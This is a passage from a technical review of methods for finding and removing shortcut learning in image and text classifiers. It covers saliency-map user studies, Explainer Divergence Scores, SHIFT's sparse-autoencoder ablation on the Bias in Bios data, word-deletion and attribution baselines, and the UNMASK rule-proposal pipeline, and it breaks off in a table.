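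Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, did include such a group. They fine-tuned a VGG16 network on PASCAL VOC photographs and asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether it would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new pictures. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar training pictures with the network's answers: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of those 12 pictures. The network had no planted shortcut, so the study measured general understanding of the model.

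People with maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's answers, compared with 55.1% for people without them, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%, higher than either group, because the network detected the animal in 10 of the 14 test pictures, counting false detections. Participants were especially poor at predicting the network's mistakes, getting 46.9% of false detections and 36.7% of misses right. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, although the researchers had chosen pictures on which it was right only 42.9% of the time.

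The participants also listed the features they thought mattered to the network. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were specific parts of the animal or things attached to it, such as legs, ears or a saddle. Without maps, the figure was 54.6%, and people mentioned the background and colours more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may lead people to overlook properties that have no particular location, such as contrast or lighting. If so, a map could make shortcuts based on those properties harder to find.

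### Information that people cannot see

The two models' maps of clean pictures have low similarity, so the maps might contain evidence of the shortcut that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human inspector with a trained classifier.

They first criticised the earlier measures. In a toy task they compared ideal maps, which highlighted a planted stripe whenever the model relied on it, with maps made of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on the "known shortcut" measure and 0.991 on "cause for concern", while the noise scored 0.965 and 0.996, so the measures barely distinguished perfect maps from useless ones. The 2022 team, however, had estimated that two random images have a similarity below 0.00023. The similarity index evidently depends heavily on how researchers prepare the images,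 so a fixed scale from weak to high similarity is unreliable. The index also can't compare maps with TCAV scores or lists of training pictures, which need different measures of similarity.

The alternative works like this:

1. Plant a cue and train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that do not, each from a different random start.
2. Compute explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model produced it.
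3. Test this classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The idea comes from information theory. For a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If defective and sound models produce explanations with the same distribution, the divergence is 0 and the loss is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. If the two sets of explanations never overlap, the divergence is 1 and the loss is 0. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

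They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. The maps came from integrated gradients. The other explanations were influential training pictures and concepts that a program extracted from the network's activations. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Pictures | Cue | Maps | Influential pictures | Concepts |
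|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100.0 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 |

All the scores are above 50%, so every kind of explanation contained some information about the shortcut. The most surprising results came from clean pictures of classes unrelated to the cue. Maps of these pictures were enough to identify the kind of model in at least 98% of cases on 3dshapes and in 59% to 69% on dSprites. Under the two-part formula above, such maps would be identical for both models, so learning the shortcut must have changed how these networks process other pictures too.

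Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign in the 3dshapes maps that a person could have used, which is consistent with the blinded participants' poor performance. They suggest that researchers look for ways to make the hidden information visible.

In their paper's subtitle, they say that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown shortcuts, but the classifier learned from labels that a blinded person wouldn't have. These labels showed which of 140 models relied on the cue, and the published tests used the same cue again. Someone had to know the cue to plant it in the training models, and that person could more simply add it to some clean pictures and see whether a model's answers change. To find an unknown shortcut, a classifier trained on some cues would have to recognise models that rely on a different one.

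## Professors and nurses: removing gender from a text classifier with SHIFT

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) gives people a list of a classifier's internal features, with example texts for each, instead of a relevance map. They then switch off the features unrelated to the task. Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on language models that were supposed to sort biographies by profession but had mostly learned to sort them by gender.

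### A training set with no male nurses

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a 2019 dataset by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, with each biography labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues made two sets from it. They trained the classifier on the ambiguous set, which contains only male professors and female nurses, so a rule based on "he" and "she" fits it as well as a rule based on the work described. They tested on the balanced set, which has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

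This problem is harder than the ones Delzer and Bender set for image classifiers, where each rare group still had eight training pictures. Here two of the four groups are empty, because all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Group DRO can't give extra weight to a group with no members, and nobody can compute a concept activation vector for gender within one profession from examples of only one gender. Marks and colleagues argue that some real tasks have the same structure, for instance when each class of data comes from a different source.

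Their main classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model with six layers. They averaged the activations of its fifth layer over all the words of a biography, then trained a linear classifier, called the head, on these averages. They repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model from Google.

On the balanced set, the Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time. These two numbers also show how it did on different kinds of people. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer that fits the profession also fits the gender. For a male nurse or a female professor, an answer that fits one contradicts the other. If P is the profession accuracy and G the gender accuracy, then with four groups of equal size

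$$\text{accuracy on groups seen in training} = P + G - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy on the other two} = P - G + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The classifier's accuracy was 99.3% on male professors and female nurses, but 24.5% on male nurses and female professors.

### The effect of a single feature

For Pythia, the team trained 19 sparse autoencoders, one for the embeddings (the vectors that first represent each word) and three for each layer. Each has 32,768 features, so there are more than 600,000 in total. To choose a few for a person to read, the team estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is the change in the output when someone overwrites that feature and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

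$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x, x') = m\big(x \,\big|\, \mathrm{do}(a = a_{x'})\big) - m(x)$$

Here m is any number computed from the model's output, a is the feature's activation, and do(a = a_{x′}) means replacing its value on the input x with its value on another input x′. If x is "The teacher" and x′ is "The teachers", m could measure how much more probable the model makes "are" than "is" as the next word. A feature for plural nouns would have a large indirect effect.

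Biographies don't come in matching pairs like this, so for SHIFT the team replaced the feature's activation with zero. They also needed a shortcut for the calculation, because measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. If a_x is the feature's activation on the biography x, the estimate is

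$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{atp}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_x} (0 - a_x)$$

Apart from the minus sign, this is gradient times input, and it fails in the same way when the output has levelled off. The team therefore averaged the gradient over N = 10 points between zero and the real activation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = \frac{k}{N}a_x}\right)(0 - a_x)$$

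This is integrated gradients applied to features instead of pixels, with a baseline of zero and the sign reversed. A zero baseline is easier to justify for features than for pixels, because a feature at zero is absent, while setting every pixel to zero still produces a black image.

Suppose a classifier's score for "nurse" depends on three features: female pronouns (with an activation of 3), female first names (1) and nursing words (1.5). The score is min(2, pronouns + names) + nursing words, so the two gender features together can add at most 2. Here the score is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

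| Feature | Exact effect of removal | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Female first names | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Nursing words | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Removing the pronouns lowers the score by only 1, because the names still add 1. Removing the names doesn't change the score, because the pronouns are enough by themselves. Attribution patching gives both gender features an effect of zero because a small change in either leaves the score at its limit. Integrated gradients lowers all the features of a layer together, so that their effects can be estimated in the same runs. The gradient is 1 over the half of this path where pronouns and names add up to less than 2, and 0 over the other half, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by what each feature adds gives an effect of −1.5 for the pronouns and −0.5 for the names. These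 sum to −2, which is the change in the score when both features are removed. Removing one feature at a time can therefore hide a shortcut that the model represents in several ways, and integrated gradients avoids the problem in this example.

Marks and colleagues found, on a sample of 30 grammar inputs, that attribution patching accurately estimated the effects of most features but underestimated effects in some early parts of the model, where integrated gradients came closer to the exact values.

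For the biographies, m was the classifier's loss, −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability it gives to the right label. Removing a helpful feature raises the loss. The team added up each feature's effects over all the words in a biography, averaged the totals over many biographies, and kept the features whose average effect was larger than 0.1. Cues that appear often are more likely to pass this threshold. A feature with an effect of 2 in 4% of the biographies and no effect in the rest would average 0.08, so it would be dropped before anyone saw it. A gender cue appears in nearly every biography, but a shortcut as rare as a tag on 1% of photographs could easily fall below the threshold.

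### From a ranked list to a circuit

So far this gives a ranked list of features. A feature circuit also shows which features affect which others. For an upstream feature u and a downstream feature d, the estimated effect of the connection is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(0 - u_x)$$

where ∂d/∂u counts only the direct influence of u on d, with everything in between held fixed. If u has an activation of 3, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 2 to m, the connection's effect is 2 × 0.5 × (−3) = −3.

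The team's clearest examples come from grammar. To choose between "has" and "have" after "The girls that the teacher sees", a model has to retain the information that "girls" is plural while it processes the singular noun "teacher". The circuit for Pythia has 86 nodes (features and error terms). Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start and end of the clause that interrupts the sentence. Information about the subject then moves to the end of that clause, where other features promote the matching verb form. The circuit shows the order of these steps, which a ranked list of the same features might not.

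To measure how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, the team set everything outside it to its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. If these give values of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, the faithfulness is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. The 86-node circuit scored 0.21. The team had deliberately kept it small enough to label by hand, so it tells a coherent story about only a fifth of the model's performance.

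A circuit can also separate mechanisms that produce the same output. Marks and colleagues grouped thousands of passages by what happened inside Pythia when it predicted the next word. In one group, the next word was always "to" before a verb. The group's circuit contained two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly and one for phrases such as "asked us to", where an object comes in between. The team says that evaluating these automatically found groups and circuits is still an open problem.

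SHIFT makes little use of the connections between features. Its judges read the features one at a time, so a ranked list would have been enough. Samuel Marks, the paper's first author, suggests in the 2024 essay *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* that future work could use a feature's place in circuits to interpret it.

### Reading 67 features

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
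2. Read each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

The Pythia classifier's circuit contained 67 features. To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the passages where it was most active and the words it made more or less likely. The passages came from The Pile, a large general collection of text, rather than from the biographies.

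The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant and set them to zero. One of these responded to words about women in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". The researchers kept another feature, which responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Many features detected gendered pronouns or names, and a few concerned the professions, including one for passages about science and academia. In the optional fourth step, the researchers retrained only the head, again on male professors and female nurses.

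The Pile surely includes male nurses and female professors, which the training set lacks. In a discussion of the essay, one reader suggested that SHIFT works mainly because of such texts. Marks replied that the training biographies alone would probably have been enough, since some features respond only to female pronouns and anyone would notice that. Those biographies couldn't rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks considered that far-fetched. The team did not test whether someone could interpret the features from the training biographies alone.

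### Results

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with five alternatives:

- **Random features:** ablate the same number of randomly chosen features.
- **Concept bottleneck probing (CBP):** choose 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and train a classifier that sees only how closely a biography's average activations match those of each word.
- **Feature skyline:** use the balanced set, with its gender labels, to ablate the 55 features in the circuit that contribute most to predicting gender.
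- **Neuron skyline:** do the same with 55 neurons, setting them to their averages instead of zero.
- **Oracle:** train the classifier on the balanced set.

A "skyline" uses information that SHIFT doesn't have and is meant to show how well a method could do. For Gemma, the researchers judged 43 of the circuit's 46 features irrelevant, so the skylines ablated 43 features or neurons. All figures are percentages on the balanced set. A gender accuracy near 50% is best because it means the classifier's answers no longer follow gender.

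| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| CBP | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT + retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
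| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to the oracle on both models without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. For Pythia, the gap between the two groups seen in training and the other two fell from about 75 percentage points to 8 after the ablation and 4 after retraining.

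Gender still predicts the label perfectly in the ambiguous set, so retraining could have taught the head to use gender again if the ablation had left clear traces of it in the activations. This did not happen, which is good evidence that the ablation removed most of the gender information that a linear classifier could use.

On Gemma, the ablation alone removed most of the dependence on gender but did other damage. By the same arithmetic as before, accuracy averaged 77.5% on the groups seen in training, close to the 74.5% on the other two. But those other two groups were at 50% and about 99%, which would fit a classifier that recognised one profession almost perfectly and misclassified nearly half the members of the other. Removing 43 features probably shifted the activations so much that the old head's dividing line was in the wrong place. Retraining the head fixed this, so retraining was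 essential for Gemma, though it had been optional for Pythia.

CBP is the fairest comparison for SHIFT in the table, since it also works without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. CBP requires a person to list legitimate cues in advance, whereas SHIFT requires them to reject illegitimate ones afterwards. SHIFT with retraining beat CBP on the worst group by 21.3 points for Pythia and 6.2 points for Gemma. On Gemma, however, SHIFT without retraining did much worse than CBP.

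The random ablation is a weak control. The researchers must have drawn the features from a much larger set than the circuit's 67, because any 55 of those would include at least 43 that they had judged irrelevant, and ablating those would surely have had some effect. Most of the features in the dictionaries are inactive on any given text. In a check on 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), at most 45% of any Pythia dictionary's features were active at all. The control therefore shows that it matters whether a feature is influential, but not how much the human judgement added. Marks and colleagues could have measured that by ablating all 67 features, or a random 55 of them, and then retraining the head, but they report neither test.

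### Why the neuron version failed

The team also planned to run SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because essentially none of the neurons made sense to them. For example, one neuron responded at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it was more related to gender or profession.

People outside the team had the same difficulty. Members of an online community of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety rated how interpretable Pythia's features and neurons were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were:

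| Selection | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 most influential for a grammar task | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 most influential for the biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The biography features had the highest ratings, probably in part because a feature for "she" is about as simple as a feature can be.

The neuron skyline uses the balanced set to choose neurons, so nobody has to interpret them. It still did much worse than SHIFT, and on Gemma it lowered worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession, so ablating them removes both. But matching the number of neurons to the number of features may not be fair, since a concept could be spread over many more than 55 neurons. Many of these "neurons" were also positions in the output of a layer or of one of its parts, a choice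 that Arora and colleagues later criticised. The comparison supports features over these neurons, but doesn't settle whether a better choice of neurons would work.

### Why SHIFT scored higher than the feature skyline

SHIFT had a higher worst-group accuracy on Pythia than the feature skyline (76.0% against 62.9%), even though the skyline used labels that SHIFT didn't have. The skyline isn't a true upper limit because it picks the features that contribute most to predicting *gender*, which are not always the ones whose removal most improves worst-group accuracy. For example, a feature for nursing words might also help predict gender if women's biographies use those words more often. A person who reads the feature would keep it, but the skyline could ablate it and remove evidence the classifier needs to identify male nurses.

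The two selections can't have been very different. Each contained 55 of the same 67 features, so they shared at least 43. SHIFT's advantage would have to come from at most 12 features.

The size of that advantage is also doubtful, because the skyline's published figures are inconsistent. A profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% imply an average accuracy of 84.2% for male nurses and female professors. Even if one of these groups were at 100%, the other would be at 68.4%, but the paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%. No other row has a discrepancy near this size. The true worst-group accuracy could be anywhere from 68.4% to about 84%, which might put the skyline above SHIFT. On Gemma, the skyline was ahead, with 56.7% to SHIFT's 50.0%. The safest conclusion is that the researchers' judgement was about as good as a selection based on gender labels.

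### What the dictionaries miss

SHIFT can't remove any part of a shortcut that is in an error term. In the layer that Pythia's classifier takes as input, the error term accounts for 12% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues include error terms in their circuits, so they can see when one has a large effect, but nobody can interpret what an error term represents.

Error terms can matter even when they account for a small share of the variance. In the grammar experiments, removing them from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, severely disrupted the model. Error terms could also allow a retrained head to recover a shortcut after the ablation. Suppose gender moves an activation by 10 units through the features and by 1 unit through the error term. Ablating the features leaves the 1 unit, and a retrained head could recover the full effect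 of 11 units by making its weight 11 times larger. The low gender accuracy after retraining suggests that this did not happen much with the biographies, but the dictionary might capture another shortcut less completely.

The team also excluded some Gemma features from both the judging and the ablation because it could not interpret them. These features respond mainly to the marker at the start of every text. They can strongly affect the output, but the words they promote are generally uninformative. If such a feature carried part of a shortcut, SHIFT would not remove it.

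Training the dictionaries also takes a lot of compute. The team trained each dictionary for Pythia on about two billion tokens, even though Pythia is tiny by current standards. For Gemma, they used dictionaries that other researchers had already published.

### Did anyone need to know about gender?

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals "even without knowing what those signals are in advance". The procedure allows for this because the judge decides whether each feature is relevant to somebody's profession, which requires understanding the task but not the shortcut.

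The experiment did not test that claim, because the researchers judged the features themselves and already knew that gender was the shortcut. They had created it by leaving male nurses and female professors out of the training set. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, Marks and colleagues describe the third step as "Ablate features that seem related to gender". This is easier than ablating whatever seems irrelevant to the task, but it requires already knowing the shortcut.

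The researchers used no blinded judges. Outside raters described features and scored how interpretable they were, but did not decide which ones to ablate. The researchers also had no comparison group that looked for the shortcut without using features. Someone who just read the training biographies might soon notice that all the nurses were women. They also didn't ask anyone to judge the features of a classifier that had no shortcut, which would have shown how often people see shortcuts that aren't there. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, so a judge who rejected every feature would have agreed with them 82% of the time.

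A blinded judge might well have succeeded. The pattern is hard to miss when more than four out of five influential features concern gender, and example passages are much easier to read than a coloured patch on a photograph. In the word-deletion experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who knew nothing about the shortcuts improved a text classifier with less help than SHIFT provides. But these reasons don't establish that a blinded judge would succeed, and the study of 200 people showed that methods that reveal a shortcut to someone who knows about it can fail with people who don't.

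Marks made a narrower claim in a 2025 online discussion. Marks was not sure the experiment shows that interpretability is useful for *discovering* a shortcut, but found it impressive that "once the spurious correlation is known", people can remove it without labelled data that isolates gender. On this view, SHIFT, like the ClArC methods, removes a known shortcut, with the advantage that it can work when the rare groups are completely empty. Even this advantage is in dispute, because *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* (2025) reports that deleting gendered words works about as well. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders that needs no human judge.

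Gender and profession are also easy to tell apart. In the 2024 essay, Marks calls the interpretation of these features "trivial" and expects the judging step to fail completely on subtler shortcuts. One example is a classifier that should label statements as true or false but instead predicts what clever people believe. Features for "true" and "true according to clever people" would respond to almost the same passages, so a person reading those passages could not tell the features apart. Marks is more hopeful about shortcuts that involve an obviously suspicious concept. If a system should check whether a vault is secure, but all its answers depend on features about the vault's cameras, a person could reasonably suspect that it is judging the camera footage and not the vault.

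## Whether sparse features were needed: simpler methods on text

SHIFT removed gender from a classifier of professors and nurses, but this doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder was necessary. In 2025, critics on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, repeated the Pythia experiment with much simpler methods.

### Ten features and a list of pronouns

Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated came from the dictionary for embeddings. Embeddings are computed before any layer processes the text, so these features can respond to the word "she" but not to how a sentence uses it. The critics ablated these ten features alone, then the other 45 alone. They also tried deleting words from the biographies and training a new linear classifier. All figures are percentages on the balanced set.

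| Change | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Ablate all 55 features (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Ablate only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Ablate only the other 45 features | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT + retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Delete gendered words, then train | 93.7 | 89.2 |

The ten embedding features did nearly as well as all 55. Switching off an embedding feature for "she" is much like deleting the word, so the critics next tested deletion. They deleted only pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles, leaving in first names and words such as "mother". The new classifier still matched SHIFT with retraining, although it too had learned only from male professors and female nurses.

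That classifier used an early layer of Pythia. On the layer that SHIFT used, deletion was only 86.5% accurate. Someone without male nurses or female professors to test on would have struggled to tell which layer was better, so the comparison is slightly biased in deletion's favor.

With another language model, the critics used none of the layers and trained a linear classifier on the average of each biography's word embeddings. It scored 92.7% after deletion, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on balanced biographies. Averaging discards word order, so the classifier could use little more than which words a biography contained, and that was enough to tell nurses from professors without the pronouns.

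SHIFT's ablation removed the classifier's dependence on gender, as intended. But if gender reaches the classifier mostly through a short list of words, any method that blocks those words will pass the same test, so passing it is little evidence that sparse features were needed. A harder test would need a shortcut that the model infers from context and that no list of words captures. The critics suggest trying to separate correct answers from flattering ones in the models that score a chatbot's replies.

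### What the reply conceded

Samuel Marks replied in the comments and agreed with the main criticism. He distinguishes showing that a method works as intended from showing that it beats simpler ones. SHIFT did work as intended, since retraining did not bring gender back, but the deletion result refutes the claim that it beats simpler methods on the biographies.

Marks is wary of arguing that SHIFT should still work where deletion fails, because SHIFT may have worked here only by doing roughly what deletion does, and would then fail in the same places. Ablating only the 45 later features, with the embedding features untouched, raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 58.5%, which is slight evidence against that worry. Marks calls results of this kind "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally, and thinks that only tests on other tasks can settle the question.

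The reply also includes what Marks calls a more minor point, that SHIFT can expose a shortcut nobody has noticed, while deletion requires knowing about it. The critics did choose to delete pronouns because they already knew about gender. But nobody has shown that SHIFT's judges could have succeeded without that knowledge, and Marks says in another discussion that linear classifiers trained on activations have also identified spurious correlations. Finding unknown shortcuts is an advantage of sparse features only if simpler methods can't do it too.

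### Relevance maps on words

The simplest candidate is a relevance map over words instead of pixels. The studies with discouraging results for relevance maps used photographs. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested word maps on planted shortcuts, using short sentences from film reviews, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Their classifiers were BERT, a widely used language model, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word.

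The team invented tokens that did not occur in the original texts and planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token marks the first class and another marks the second.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens predict the class only if a third token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the class.

The last two imitate real shortcuts made up of several words. Other researchers had found that BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means nothing by itself. For these two kinds, the team also put single tokens into other texts without changing the label, so that no single token was a reliable cue.

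About one training text in six contained a complete shortcut. On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, classifiers trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained without the shortcut scored 50%. The first group therefore relied on the planted tokens, so a faithful map should rank those tokens first.

A network represents each token as a vector, so the gradient for a token is also a vector, and attribution methods have to reduce it to a single score. The same token can come out as very important or irrelevant depending on how they do this. For example, if the gradient is (3, −3) and the token's vector is (1, 1), the gradient's length is about 4.2, but the average of its entries is 0, and so is gradient times input, which is 3 × 1 + (−3) × 1.

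The team measured precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. It counted the top one for a single token and the top two for the other kinds. On the full-length film reviews, the percentages were:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 100 | 50 | 52 | 99 | 87 | 96 |
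| Gradient, average | 25 | 27 | 20 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Gradient times input | 100 | 35 | 81 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 99 | 67 | 80 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 100 | 71 | 79 | 99 | 62 | 61 |
| LIME | 100 | 66 | 80 | 99 | 77 | 71 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient was clearly the best measure, with a precision of at least 99% in seven of the nine combinations of text and shortcut. The average of the same gradient was nearly useless. For the ordered-pair shortcut in toxic comments, a reader would have had to check about two entries to find both tokens in a list ranked by length, and about 72 in a list ranked by average.

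On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave exactly the same scores as gradient times input. BERT probably rescales its input vectors to a standard size, so shrinking them towards zero doesn't change what the later layers receive, and the method averages the same information repeatedly. Replacing each word with a placeholder token makes a better baseline, but it still did much worse than the gradient's length on shortcuts with several tokens.

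Poor results with text maps can therefore come from a detail of the calculation. Another team found that maps identified single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to that team's choice of the average. Results also depend on the kind of shortcut. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut but only 35% of the tokens in the contextual one. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut can't choose a method to suit it, because they don't know which kind it is.

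Given these results, a good word-level map would probably have exposed the pronouns in SHIFT's biographies, since "she" and "he" are single-token cues in nearly every text. But nobody read the maps in this study. The team knew which tokens were planted and used a program to count them, so the test corresponds to checking a known shortcut in texts that contain it. The study also did not measure how often the maps highlight a cue that a classifier ignores, which was a serious problem with the hospital tags on photographs.

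A person reading the highlights might easily notice a strange token that keeps appearing at the top. A rule about word order would be harder to notice, because a map marks both tokens without showing how they work together. Bastings and colleagues kept to word-based shortcuts partly because they doubted that anyone could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

### Letting a language model propose the rules

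*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) avoids reading highlights by having a language model suggest possible shortcuts and then testing each one automatically. Its main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Classifiers trained on MNLI are known to predict that a hypothesis follows if it repeats many of the premise's words, and that it contradicts the premise if it contains a word such as "not".

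**Proposing rules.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, it suggests up to five surface patterns that should not matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as "the hypothesis contains one of these 21 negation words" or "the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it does not. Removing faulty and duplicate rules leaves 172 of the original 625.

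A program filters the rules by running each one on the examples and comparing the results with the labels. The main measure is the odds ratio. If 30 of 100 contradictions contain a negation word and 13 of 100 other pairs do, the odds are 30/70 and 13/87, and their ratio is about 2.9. A rule passes if its ratio is at least 1.5 and the link is statistically significant after correcting for the number of rules tested. It must then pass again on held-out data. The program also drops rules that are true for more than 90% of a class, assuming they help define the class. It keeps the ten rules with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.

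**Testing whether the classifier uses the rule.** A cue can predict the label in the data without the classifier relying on it. The first check takes examples where the rule points to the wrong label and measures whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often. For the second check, GPT-4o edits texts so that the rule becomes false but the right answer stays the same. A program confirms that the rule is false, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the right answer is unchanged. The classifier counts as using the rule if the edits lower the probability it gives the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

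For retraining, each confirmed rule splits the training examples for each label into two groups, those where the rule is true and those where it is false. These groups replace the hand-made group labels that Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and similar repairs normally require.

On MNLI, the procedure recovered the known shortcuts. Nine of the ten rules passed the editing test for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained variant. Removing the overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability BERT gave to "follows" by 11 to 15 points.

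The rule with the highest odds ratio, 10, failed the test for both models. It was true if the premise contained a word such as "always" and the hypothesis a word such as "never". Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as a strong pattern in the data that the model does not exploit. But the rule is better described as unconfirmed, because the average fall was 7.4 points, larger than for two rules that passed on BERT. The test also had only 27 distinct edited examples and, by their own calculation, about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

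A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that the right answer had stayed the same in 94. But an edit changes more than the one cue, and when a text matched several rules, GPT-4o often removed those cues together. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on the effect of any one rule.

### Did the repairs work?

HANS is a test set for the word-overlap shortcut. Its hypotheses reuse words from the premise, whether or not they follow from it. For example, "The actor thanked the judge" reuses the words of "The judge thanked the actor" but doesn't follow from it. The original BERT classifier scored about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best repair raised this by 12.6 points to 65.0% and lowered the score on ordinary MNLI examples by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

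These gains came from training the classifier together with a small model whose only input is which rules are true of each text. The two models make predictions jointly, so training rewards the classifier less for learning what the rules already predict. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, gave no real improvement on HANS and lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points.

DFR did best on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of identities such as Muslim or gay are correlated with toxicity. It has 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities with toxic or not toxic. With the automatic rules, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study with hand-made labels had reached 70.1%. Six of the ten rules contained identity words, and together they covered all eight identities except male and female,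 although gender was the entire shortcut in SHIFT's experiment.

Ravuru and Srivastava also compared their rules with cheaper ways to find candidates, using the same DFR procedure on BERT each time:

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
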